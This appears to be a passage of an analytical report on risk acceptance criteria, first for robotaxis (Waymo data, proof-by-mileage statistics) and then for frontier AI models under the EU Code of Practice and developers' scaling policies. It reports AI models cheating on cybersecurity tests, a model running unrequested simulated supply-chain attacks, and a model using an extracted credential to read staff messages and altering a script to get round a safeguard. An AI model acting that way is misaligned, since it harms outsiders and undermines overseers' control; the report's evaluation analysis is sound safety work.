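| Criterion | Limit in its own units | Deaths a year for the fleet | Years without a death needed as proof |
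|---|---|---|---|
| PRB, average driver | 5 deaths per billion km | 0.6 | 5 |
| EU example figure | 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour | 0.4 | 7.5 |
| MEM, passengers only | 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per passenger-hour | 0.13 | 22.5 |

The table leaves out GAMAB because its limit depends on the reference. If the reference is an earlier robotaxi fleet that causes 0.42 deaths a year, the proof takes about seven years. The French targets allow the fleet 0.68 fatal accidents a year when the reference is urban public transport, which takes 4.4 years to prove, and 0.15 when it is ordinary road traffic, which takes 20 years.

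ALARP has no single risk limit to meet. Junietz and colleagues set it aside for motorway driving because EN 50126 gives no values for its boundaries. They cite other engineers who place the boundaries near the yearly risk of dying on the road (10⁻⁴) and of being struck by lightning (10⁻⁷). In the example city, these boundaries correspond to 100 and 0.1 deaths a year. Eleven days without a death could show that the fleet is below the upper boundary, but ALARP would still require evidence that every affordable safety measure had been taken.

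### Driving without a death

The last column of the table comes from a short calculation. If a fleet causes deaths independently of one another at an average rate r, the probability that it causes none over an exposure T (a distance or a number of hours) is:

P(no deaths) = e^(−r × T)

The regulator wants T to be so long that a fleet exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of getting through without a death. Since e⁻³ is about 0.05, r × T has to be about 3:

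exposure without a death ≈ 3 / limit

For PRB, this gives 3 / (5 deaths per billion km) = 600 million kilometres, which the example fleet would drive in five years. The EU figure requires 30 million hours, and MEM requires 90 million passenger-hours. Showing that the fleet meets a MEM limit based on today's child mortality would take 90 years.

Engineers call this 95% confidence. It means that a fleet at or above the limit would rarely pass the test, not that a fleet that passes is 95% likely to be safe. Proving a positive risk balance would take 14 months at 50% confidence and 7.7 years at 99%.

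*Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock (2016), applied this reasoning to automated vehicles early on. Kalra and Paddock calculated that the vehicles would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. They concluded that developers cannot show before launch, by test driving alone, that their cars cause few enough deaths.

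The test also rejects many good fleets. The example fleet is 30% safer than human drivers, but it would cause 2.1 deaths on average in five years and has only a 12% chance of causing none. Even a fleet ten times safer than human drivers would fail about a quarter of the time.

### When the fleet causes a death

If a death occurs, a fleet must drive further to show that it meets the criterion, but one death does not prove that the fleet is too dangerous. The factor of 3 becomes 4.7 with one death, 6.3 with two and 7.8 with three. For PRB, the example fleet would need 7.9 years with one death, compared with five years with none.

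The operator should commit to the length of the test in advance. Suppose it plans to stop after five years but continues to 7.9 years if somebody dies. A fleet no safer than human drivers then has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to nearly 8%. Each further extension would raise that probability again.

Evidence of danger can arrive much sooner. A fleet as safe as human drivers has only about a 2% chance of causing three or more deaths in its first year, so three deaths in that year would give a regulator good reason to stop the fleet.

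When a fleet is only somewhat safer than human drivers, some deaths are almost certain during the proof, and the regulator has to decide how many are few enough. Kalra and Paddock give a formula for the exposure this takes:

exposure = r × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (h − r))²

Here h is the human death rate and r is the fleet's true rate. The value 1.645 sets the confidence at 95%, and 0.842 gives the fleet an 80% chance of passing. With h at 0.6 deaths a year and r at 0.42, the example fleet needs to drive for 80 years, during which it would cause about 34 deaths. Kalra and Paddock's own example, a fleet 20% safer than American drivers, needs to drive more than 11 billion miles.

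The exposure grows so quickly because the formula squares the gap between the two rates. A fleet exactly as safe as its reference satisfies GAMAB, but this method could never show it because the gap is zero. If the regulator accepted a fleet up to 20% worse than its reference, it would still take about 370 years to show that an equally safe fleet qualifies. ALARP has a similar problem with the sensor that would prevent 0.1 of the fleet's 0.42 deaths. Confirming that benefit from road deaths would take almost 200 years, so the operator has to estimate it by testing the sensor.

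The human rate can also change during the test. Kalra and Paddock note that the American death rate per mile fell by more than a third between 1994 and 2013. If the human rate in the example city fell from 0.6 to 0.5 deaths a year, the proof would take six years without a death instead of five.

A larger fleet can finish the required driving sooner. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a death rate to within 20% takes 8.8 billion miles of driving. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among engineers, a contributor asked why they assumed a fleet of only a hundred cars. A hundred thousand cars, each driven for an hour a day on 250 days a year, would cover that distance in 14 years. In the example city, 40,000 cars could complete the 80 fleet-years in two calendar years, but the city would have to allow all of them on the road before anyone knew how dangerous they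 were.

### When the software changes

All these calculations assume that the system and its use stay the same, as Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a message that Jones (2025) quotes. Robotaxi companies keep updating their software and adding new streets, so the assumption rarely holds for long.

Suppose the example fleet gets a major update every three months. Each version drives 30 million kilometres, over which human drivers would cause 0.15 deaths on average. A version only as safe as human drivers would have an 86% chance of causing no deaths in that time, so a regulator learns almost nothing from a quarter without a death.

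If the regulator restarted the mileage count after every update, the fleet would never drive enough to show that it meets the criterion. Counting all the miles since launch would assume that the new version is at least as safe as the old ones, which is what the regulator needs to find out. How much of the earlier driving still counts should depend on what the update changes. A new menu on the passenger's screen leaves the braking unchanged, but a new pedestrian detector replaces one of the parts that matter most, so the operator needs to run fresh tests.

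### Waymo's crash record

Waymo has by far the most detailed published record. Its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers over the same distance. Its published figures imply roughly these totals:

| Crashes involving | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
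|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| An airbag in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

The figures for human drivers come from police crash records and traffic counts in the counties where Waymo operates. They cover only passenger vehicles and exclude freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crash rates are usually higher in dense districts. Waymo's own crash figures come from reports that companies must file with the American road safety regulator, whoever was at fault.

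Chance cannot explain the difference in serious crashes. The three recorded crashes are consistent with a true average of up to 7.8 over this distance, which would still be 87% below the human figure.

The 82% reduction for injuries depends partly on a correction for human crashes that nobody reported to the police, which the regulator estimates at 32% of injury crashes. Without the correction, the reduction would be about 74%. The figures for serious injuries and airbags include no such correction, so they probably make human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

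The reduction also depends on how often local human drivers crash. The human rate of injury crashes is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, while Waymo's rate is only slightly higher, so the reduction is 90% in San Francisco and 71% in Phoenix. In Los Angeles it is 65%. A regulator who required a tenfold reduction would accept the cars only in San Francisco, where they barely meet the requirement.

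Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%, from 93 to 7, so there is no sign that Waymo's cars make walking more dangerous, as the example fleet does. Waymo's weakest result is for front-to-rear crashes, which fell by only 48% and make up almost half of its injury crashes. Waymo's cars are still in fewer of these crashes than human drivers are, unlike Koopman and Widen's imaginary fleet that other cars hit from behind twice as often.

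### Checks on Waymo's comparison

Waymo chose the method, but it publishes the underlying data along with the results, so others can repeat the calculation. Kusano and colleagues described the method in two peer-reviewed papers with Waymo's data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that their comparison at 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer crashes with reported injuries and 55% fewer crashes reported to the police. The larger record since then has strengthened the result. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reports an 85% reduction in suspected serious injuries at 56.7 million miles.

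*Where ADS Crashes Differ* also offers a partial check that doesn't require mileage, because it looks only at the mix of crash types. If Waymo's intersection crashes fell by more than its crashes in general, they should make up a smaller share of the total, and the paper's results are consistent with that. But the analysis covers every company that files reports, not just Waymo. It also cannot confirm that crashes became rarer, because a fleet with twice as many crashes of every type would have the same mix.

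Insurance claims help answer Koopman and Widen's objection that a comparison with old cars gives automation credit for modern safety equipment. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, bodily-injury claims were 92% lower than for all human drivers and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars. Better equipment therefore explains little of the difference. Waymo worked on the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so the study is not fully independent.

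Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers, including drunk ones. If careful drivers in these cities had half the average rate of injury crashes, just as careful drivers in the example city had half the average rate of deaths, Waymo's rate would still be about a third of theirs.

Waymo's safety record has other limits that are harder to overcome. Quartz (2026) reports criticism that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, so the record cannot support a launch on country roads. Waymo also cannot adjust for the time of day, although driving late at night is more dangerous. It leaves out crashes that its cars may have contributed to without touching anyone. Police data leave out such vehicles too, so the comparison is fair in this respect, but it would miss a robotaxi that made two other cars collide.

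Waymo's answer on extra traffic is weaker. It argues that overall driving would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes, but the net effect depends on how much human driving its cars replace. At 18% of the human rate of injury crashes, they would cause more injury crashes than they prevent if less than 18% of their distance replaced human driving. That seems unlikely for a taxi service, though a fleet that mostly attracted bus passengers could come close.

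### Too few miles to judge deaths

Waymo says it does not list deaths separately because its cars have not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. A rough calculation supports this. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American rate since 2014 at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. Over the distance Waymo has driven, that rate would mean 3.0 to 3.8 deaths.

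Waymo counts three crashes with serious injuries, a category that includes deaths, so at most three of its counted crashes were fatal. If none was fatal, the record would only just satisfy the rule of 3. If all three were, and each killed one person, Waymo's death rate would be close to the human average. The national rate is a poor benchmark anyway, because it includes driving on motorways and country roads.

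Waymo's cars now drive more than 4 million miles a week (Waymo, 2026). If they had caused one death so far and caused no more, they would need about 340 to 430 million miles to show a death rate below the national one. They would reach the higher figure in the spring of 2027.

That proof would cover all software versions together, since Waymo combines them in its statistics. Splitting the record would leave too few crashes per version for a precise comparison, and this problem is much greater for deaths than for serious injuries. Human drivers in these cities have 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, so a new version that drove 14 million miles without one would pass the rule of 3. At 4 million miles a week, the whole fleet could do that in less than a month. The same proof for deaths would take more than a year. Serious injuries are therefore the more practical measure for checking an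 update, although Koopman and Widen warn that they may not predict deaths reliably.

### Simulation before launch

Before launch, a company has no such record and relies mainly on simulation. The engineers who adapted the drug-approval procedure PrOACT-URL to automated driving tried their method on an example system for German motorways. The system drives at up to 130 km/h, cannot change lanes, and brakes gently to a stop in its lane if the person in the car ignores a request to take over. Its control software is similar to software that the European research project L3Pilot assessed.

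The engineers ran two kinds of simulation. In short scenes that began with a conflict, they measured how often the system and a model of a human driver crashed. In longer stretches of ordinary traffic, they measured how often each kind of conflict arose. Both measurements matter because a car that keeps its distance may rarely need to brake hard, even if it brakes no better than a person.

The system had 57% fewer crashes than the human model when another car cut in front of it, but only 11.5% fewer when it passed a motorway entrance. It matched the human model or did slightly worse when it approached the end of a traffic jam or a pedestrian crossed the motorway, although the collisions with pedestrians were less severe. When nobody took over, the system stopped in the lane, which caused additional crashes. Other cars also cut in more often, probably because the system left larger gaps. After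 weighting each type of conflict by its share of German accidents, the engineers estimated 31.8% fewer crashes overall.

The engineers concluded that the system would probably achieve a positive risk balance. But their estimate covers all crashes and does not show whether deaths would fall by as much. They also did not check whether the more frequent cut-ins were more dangerous than usual. A few bad results in fast collisions with pedestrians or stationary cars could outweigh the benefit of avoiding many minor crashes.

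Scenarios missing from the simulation could also change whether the criterion is met. If simulation gave 0.42 deaths a year for the example fleet and the missing scenarios added 0.18, the fleet would no longer be safer than human drivers. To reduce such gaps, European projects are linking scenario databases so that a developer can search them together. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* describes measures of how well the selected scenarios cover an ODD. These would help with rare situations that somebody has already recorded, but less with those that only automated cars create.

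Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its system in place of one of the drivers. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. These are impressive results for deaths, where road data are scarcest. But every case began as a human crash, so this study also could not reveal new kinds of crash that the system might cause.

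Simulated traffic can reveal unexpected problems if the other road users react freely instead of following a script. *TeraSim* (2025) describes such a simulator and a test of Autoware Universe, an open-source driving system. In about 6,000 runs, the system crashed roughly once every 240 miles, about 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The simulator gave the planning software perfect information about its surroundings, so this rate excludes crashes caused by errors in detecting other road users.

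*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of the same software in simulation and on a track at the University of Michigan. The software showed only 6 of the 14 driving skills examined and crashed about once every 330 miles, and the tests revealed several previously unknown dangerous scenarios. A regulator can therefore reject a very bad system after modest testing, but it is much harder to tell whether a system is slightly safer or slightly more dangerous than human drivers.

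Junietz and colleagues recommend starting with few cars and watching them closely, and give airliners as an example. According to Airbus statistics, each new generation at first had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the aircraft already flying, but the lowest rate after five to ten years. Few of the new aircraft were flying at first, so the overall accident rate did not visibly rise. A regulator who applied PRB or GAMAB strictly to each generation's first years would have rejected every generation.

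Starting with a small fleet also makes the proof take longer. With 100 cars instead of 1,000, the example fleet would need 50 years without a death to show that it meets PRB. In the meantime, the operator can record near misses, which are far more common, but engineers do not know exactly how near misses relate to crashes.

### Effectively no fleet incidents

A German proposal from 2025, "effectively no fleet incidents" (ENFLI), would set a limit on dangerous failures far below what road data could confirm. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* previews the proposal, under which a dangerous failure should be so improbable that the manufacturer does not expect even one in the whole fleet over the product's lifetime.

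Fraunhofer argues that MEM, GAMAB, ALARP and PRB are all inconsistent with the field record of mature, safety-critical automotive systems. If 100,000 cars each use a driver assistance system for 1,000 hours, they accumulate 100 million hours. Even at a limit of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, the system would have almost a 10% chance of killing at least one person in that time. At the EU's example figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, it would cause ten deaths.

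ENFLI normally counts violations of the safety goals that engineers define under ISO 26262, rather than deaths, and weights them by how dangerous they are. In the simplest version, a violation at integrity level D counts in full, and each lower level counts a tenth as much as the one above. Experts can adjust the weights, for example when a failure is dangerous only in rare circumstances.

The charge of inconsistency seems too strong, because the preview gives no field statistics to support it and a system that does much better than a limit does not contradict the limit. GAMAB could even require a new braking system to match the good record of a mature one, if engineers used the mature system as the reference. ALARP would also require far fewer failures wherever they could be prevented at low cost. The criticism is more convincing against a manufacturer that treats the MEM or PRB limit as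 a design target and does not try to do better.

ENFLI also suits some failures better than others. A manufacturer can reasonably aim never to have a software fault steer a car into oncoming traffic, but it cannot promise that nobody will ever die in a crash with one of its robotaxis, because other drivers run red lights and hit them. The proposal counts only the system's own violations, which avoids this problem but means it cannot replace a comparison of total harm.

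The limit also depends on fleet size. If a manufacturer accepts a 1% chance of a serious failure over the product's lifetime, a system used for 100 million hours can be allowed to fail once in 10 billion hours, while a system used for 1 million hours can be allowed to fail a hundred times as often. A company could relax its limit by dividing one large fleet into several small products, much as several companies could each use a full MEM allowance.

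The example fleet would drive 20 million hours in five years. Keeping the chance of a fatal failure in that time to 1% would mean at most 0.002 fatal failures a year, and by the rule of 3 the fleet would have to drive for 1,500 years without one to show this. The manufacturer would have to argue almost entirely from the system's design, for example by showing that the car would hit a pedestrian only if two independent detectors both missed them. That argument depends on evidence that the detectors don't fail together, as they would if fog blinded both.

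## Comparing a frontier model with its predecessors or with people

A developer could compare a frontier AI model with an earlier model, as under GAMAB, or with the people whose work it takes over, as under positive risk balance (PRB). Either comparison requires a suitable reference.

### What a comparison needs

Robotaxis meet the conditions for a comparison so easily that people rarely mention them. Human drivers do the same job, kilometres driven measure exposure, authorities record road deaths, and society has long accepted the risk of human driving. Frontier models meet these conditions fairly well for everyday harms, such as bad medical advice or a coding agent deleting a customer's files, but badly for catastrophes, such as a biological attack that kills millions with a model's help.

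A new model usually takes over the conversations and tasks of the one before it, so the earlier model is a natural reference for everyday harms. But developers release frontier models for abilities that earlier models lacked, and much of the catastrophic risk comes from those abilities. If only the new model can help someone attack a power grid, for example, there is no earlier record of that use to compare it with.

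Exposure is harder to measure for frontier models than for cars. A developer could count tasks, but tasks get longer as models improve. Suppose an older agent makes a serious error once in 1,000 ten-minute tasks, and a newer one once in 500 two-hour tasks. The newer agent makes twice as many serious errors per task but only one-sixth as many per hour. Neither unit is very useful for measuring the risk of a catastrophe, because one user with one plan may be enough to cause it. Once a developer has published a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can count how often people use the model.

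Everyday harms can in principle be counted. Developers who sign the EU's code of practice for frontier models, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, promise to report a death within ten days of learning that their model was involved. It is harder to establish that a model's advice caused a death than that a car did, but the records will grow. There is no such record for catastrophes. If a model runs for six months without causing one, the rule of 3 lets us conclude with 95% confidence only that it causes fewer than six a year, and by then its developer may have replaced it.

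The last condition is that somebody has accepted the reference's risk. If nobody has objected to a model that has been on sale for six months, that may be only because nobody knows how dangerous it is.

### The safe reference model in the EU code

The nearest counterpart to GAMAB is in the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies use this voluntary code to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter concerns "systemic risks" from the most advanced models. Every assessment must cover four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

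A company normally has to put a model through a full risk assessment, including tests by independent evaluators, before it goes on the market. It can leave out parts of this for a "similarly safe or safer model". To claim that status, it compares the model with a "safe reference model", separately for each systemic risk:

1. It picks a reference that was on the market before the Code appeared, or that has completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. In the latter case the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, must also have received the report.
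2. It confirms that it knows enough about the reference's design, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models. For another developer's model, the company needs everything that a full assessment would require, including the parameters.
3. It confirms that there are no other reasonable grounds to consider the reference's risk unacceptable.
4. It looks for ways in which the new model could cause harm that differ materially from those of the reference, and must find none.
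5. It runs short benchmark tests of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The new model must not score higher on any of them, apart from a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
6. It checks that no known difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards could foreseeably raise the risk materially.

The company has to add a safety margin for uncertainty and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office. In return, it does not have to hire independent evaluators for that risk, or give outside evaluators free access after release. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the updated report otherwise due every six months. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, it does not have to publish summaries of its safety framework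 and model report either.

This closely resembles the French procedure in which a shuttle operator lists every difference from an existing system and shows that none makes the shuttle less safe. But the French authorities want the reference system to have at least two years of good service. Under the Code, a model released last month can be the reference, and one on sale in July 2025 meets the requirement in step 1 even if nobody has judged its risk. Step 3 excludes such a model only if the company has reason to think it is dangerous.

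The Code is stricter than GAMAB in one respect. Under GAMAB only the total risk counts, so a faster train with better brakes can pass, but a more capable model fails step 5 however good its safeguards are. This is reasonable because users can sometimes trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, and someone who steals the parameters can remove them. The company also makes each comparison separately, so a low score for cyberattacks cannot offset a higher one for biological weapons.

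A new frontier model will therefore rarely qualify. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that GPT-6 Astra has reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capabilities, which none of the company's earlier models had done, so no predecessor could be a safe reference for that risk. The provision suits smaller models better. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a recorded talk, gives the example of a company that trains three sizes of a model together and demonstrates the safety of the largest. If the smaller ones have similar safeguards, repeating all the work for them would add little.

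Unlike GAMAB in France, the Code's comparison is not a condition for release. A model that fails it can still go on the market after a full assessment, in which the company judges the risk against limits it has set itself.

The reference can also lose its status, for example if new evidence shows it is dangerous. The company then has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. The product may be obsolete by then, although the company's general duty to keep risks acceptable continues throughout.

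### Comparison with a rival's model

The Code also contains a comparison that does not require the reference model to have been judged safe. Under the Code, a company need not protect a model against theft if it is less capable than a model whose parameters anyone can download, because a thief would gain nothing that was not already freely available. This reasoning is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

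Frontier developers have used the same idea in their own policies, with rivals' models as the reference. Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would determine the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

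Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as an argument that its own systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If the company considers industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly with such an analysis, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. Otherwise the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide.

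The company also promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even when its marginal contribution is small. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that the risk reports cover both absolute and marginal risk. A reader given only the marginal figure could mistake a dangerous model for a safe one because other companies' models are also dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter still criticized the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one, calling it "massive".

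OpenAI's clause, in its *Preparedness Framework*, allows the company to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025 and still called it the foundation of its approach in May 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Under *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had changed and would announce any adjustment publicly. It would also have to find that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would even consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

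A comparison also helps determine which harms OpenAI's framework covers. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the framework applies to a threat only if it is "net new" and meets other requirements. Google DeepMind took a position similar to its competitors' in February 2025, when its *Frontier Safety Framework* said that the company's adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

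GAMAB requires a reference with a good record, whereas a marginal-risk clause makes a release easier to justify when a rival's model is more dangerous. The company also has mostly external information about the rival's model, which would not qualify as a reference under the Code without full information about it.

The argument is more convincing for some kinds of harm than for others. Suppose two equally capable models are on sale, and either one alone would create a 1% chance per year of a catastrophic attack by its users. Most attackers need only one of them, so both together might create a 1.1% chance, with the second adding only 0.1 percentage points. If the danger is instead that a model itself does something catastrophic that nobody asked for, each model adds its own 1% and the total is almost 2%. In that case, the presence of the first model does very little to justify selling the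 second.

Even for misuse, the argument cannot justify the whole industry's behaviour. Each of ten companies can truthfully say that it adds little to the risk created by the other nine, yet the risk would not exist if all ten had held back. A single company cannot remove the risk its rivals create, but a government that can regulate them all could. Anthropic's extra duty to press for regulation partly addresses this.

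Anthropic's policy also ties its standard to competitors' behaviour. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with highly capable models can argue convincingly that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safeguards and delay its own models until it can. If only one competitor adopts a much better safeguard, and Anthropic could copy it at similar cost, Anthropic promises a significant effort to do so but not necessarily a delay. The promise of delay therefore does not apply if even one relevant competitor cannot make a convincing argument.

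### How the bar can fall

Under GAMAB, each safer system can raise the bar for the next. A rule that allows a small increase over the predecessor has the opposite effect. Suppose each release may add 20% to the risk of the one before. After five releases, the risk is:

1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.5 times the original

After ten releases, the risk is more than six times the original, but a regulator who compared each model only with the one before it would never see a large increase.

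Tests may also miss increases of this size. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often frontier models broke the rules of cybersecurity tests, for example by taking prohibited shortcuts. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 did so in 67 of 475 runs, or 14.1%. The rate was 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the later models had a similar number of runs, chance alone could explain these differences. An evaluator would need about 2,500 runs of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of a fifth, from 12% to 14.4%, with 95% confidence. That many runs is practical for simulated tasks, but the evaluator has to plan for them.

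The Code's allowance for "minor increases" could lead to a series of them, but its wording seems to prevent a long one. A similarly safe model has usually skipped parts of the full assessment, so it should not qualify as the reference for the next model. The company would have to compare the next model with the original reference, which would show the accumulated difference, or complete a full assessment. This works only if the AI Office insists on that reading of the Code.

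The simplest remedy is to keep the reference fixed. Suppose each release is 20% riskier than the last, and none may exceed the original model's risk by more than 20%. The first release passes at 1.2 times the original risk, and the second fails at 1.44 times. Anthropic uses a similar approach in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold concerns work that would otherwise require a world-leading specialist. The policy illustrates "otherwise" with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a model cannot stay below the threshold merely because last year's model was almost as dangerous.

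Marginal-risk clauses have no fixed reference of this kind. OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the rival, but its standard can still fall to just above that of the least careful company.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

In September 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that others rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The attacks were all simulated, but nobody had asked for them and their targets were outside the task. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for a pre-release version of Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

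Astra did this more than four times as often as Sol, so on this measure it fails any test that requires a model to be at least as safe as its predecessor. Under the Code, the higher rate would count as a known difference in tendencies, and OpenAI could hardly call Astra similarly safe for the risks concerned.

OpenAI's own evaluation ranks the two models the other way round. Its system card, which reports a model's safety tests, describes Astra as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports the figures behind this. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors recorded 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol. Astra's flagged actions included using a credential it had extracted to read staff messages and changing a script to get round a safeguard.

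Both results can be correct because they concern different situations, much as an automated car can be better than people on motorways and worse in towns. Which model is safer overall depends on how often each situation arises in use. If Sol's flags came from the same number of tasks as Astra's, the rate of serious flags in ordinary work is about 6 per 10,000 tasks for Astra and 13 for Sol. If every task resembles either AISI's simulation or OpenAI's, and each unrequested attack is as bad as one serious flag, Astra does more harm than Sol when more than about one task in 320 resembles AISI's. If an attack is ten times as bad as a flag, the threshold falls to one task in 3,200. Nobody has published the share of tasks that resemble AISI's simulation, so a developer and a regulator could both use sound data and reach opposite conclusions.

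Safeguards complicate the comparison further. AISI had switched them off for Astra, so the result describes the model's tendencies, not the risk from the finished product. Suppose Astra's safeguards stop 90% of such attacks and Sol's stop half. The rates would then be 2.9% for Astra and 3.2% for Sol, and the new product would look slightly safer although its underlying model behaves much worse. A regulator should want to know the rates both with and without safeguards, because the product's safety depends on safeguards that somebody may find a way round.

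There is also no reason to treat Sol's 6.3% as acceptable. If Astra had scored 6%, it would have passed the comparison while still attacking outsiders in about one run in 17, and a company would dismiss an employee who behaved like that.

### Comparing a model with people

PRB compares the model with people instead of with its predecessor. It works best for a bounded task that people already do and for which their errors are recorded. Suppose a hospital group's pharmacists check one million prescriptions a year and miss 500 dangerous ones, while a model checking the same prescriptions would miss 300. The job is the same, each prescription is a unit of exposure, and the hospitals have tolerated the pharmacists' error rate for years.

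The hospitals could also show quickly that the model misses fewer dangerous prescriptions than the pharmacists do. With the formula that Kalra and Paddock used for cars, the hospitals would need to recheck about 46,000 prescriptions, which is 17 days of work. The example robotaxi fleet needed 80 years for a similar proof about deaths. The hospitals need less time because overlooked dangerous prescriptions are much more common than fatal crashes, and because the gap between the model and the pharmacists is larger than the gap between the robotaxis and human drivers.

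Comparing the model with pharmacists raises the same problems as comparing robotaxis with human drivers, on a smaller scale. The pharmacists' average includes people who are tired at the end of a night shift, and the model might do better overall but worse on prescriptions for children. If the model misjudges a combination of drugs, it will make the same mistake on the same day in every hospital that uses it.

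For many tasks, nobody has recorded how often people go wrong. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra produced one serious flag per 1,600 tasks. At that rate, a programmer who completed 400 tasks a year would bypass a safeguard, or do something similar, once every four years. That may be better or worse than real programmers, but no company seems to publish the rate for its own staff. A company could compare the two by monitoring its programmers and the model in the same way.

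A good result for prescriptions also applies only to prescriptions. The hospitals control how they use the model, much as an ODD confines a robotaxi to certain streets. But the developer sells the same model to people who will use it for thousands of other tasks, including some that no employer would ask anyone to do. PRB can therefore help a hospital decide whether to use the model, but it cannot settle whether the developer should release it.

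For catastrophes, there is no reliable human baseline to compare a model with. No biological attack has killed a million people in the 80 years since 1945. By the rule of 3, this implies only that such attacks happen less than once in 27 years on average, with 95% confidence. The true rate could be close to that or a thousand times lower. Depending on which rate a developer used, it could claim to be no worse than people while accepting a yearly chance of such an attack of almost 4%, or only a thousandth of that. The record also comes from a period when very few people had the necessary skills, and a capable model might change that.

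### The case for counting benefits

Supporters of net-benefit reasoning can answer that withholding a model also causes deaths. RAND made the same point about delay in its study of launch dates for automated cars. A capable model may speed up the search for new drugs, and defenders of computer networks can use it to find weaknesses before attackers do. If only the careful developers hold back, people lose those benefits and still face the risk from everyone else's models. Anthropic takes this view when it says it aims for the benefits of its models to exceed their costs for the world at large.

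Suppose a model would save 10,000 lives a year through better medicine but add a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills 10 million people. The expected loss is 1,000 lives a year, so the model saves an expected net 9,000. If the benefits and the danger are spread evenly over eight billion people, each person's yearly risk of death falls by about 1.1 in a million. Everyone then has a reason to agree to the release beforehand, which is the test the German ethics commission took from vaccination.

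The argument is strong if the figures are right, but the 1 in 10,000 is a guess about an event that has never happened. If the true chance is ten times as high, the benefit disappears, and if it is twenty times as high, the model causes, on average, 10,000 more deaths a year than it prevents. An error of that size in the pharmacists' case would show up within days.

Errors in estimating risk are also harder to correct for frontier models than for robotaxis. A city can withdraw its robotaxis after a few deaths, but the first sign that a model's catastrophic risk was underestimated could be the catastrophe itself, and nobody can recall parameters that people have already downloaded. This favours releasing models in stages and stopping when small failures appear, though the probability of a catastrophe would still be unknown.

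Anthropic must explain in its risk reports whether it thinks the benefits justify the risks, and why. Its policy sets no rule for weighing a benefit such as curing a disease against a slightly higher chance of disaster. Two company officers make the final decision unless marginal risk plays a major role. Publishing the reasoning at least lets others dispute it, which would be easier if the reports gave the assumed probabilities and showed how large an error would reverse the result.

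## Absolute limits and reasonable practicability for frontier models

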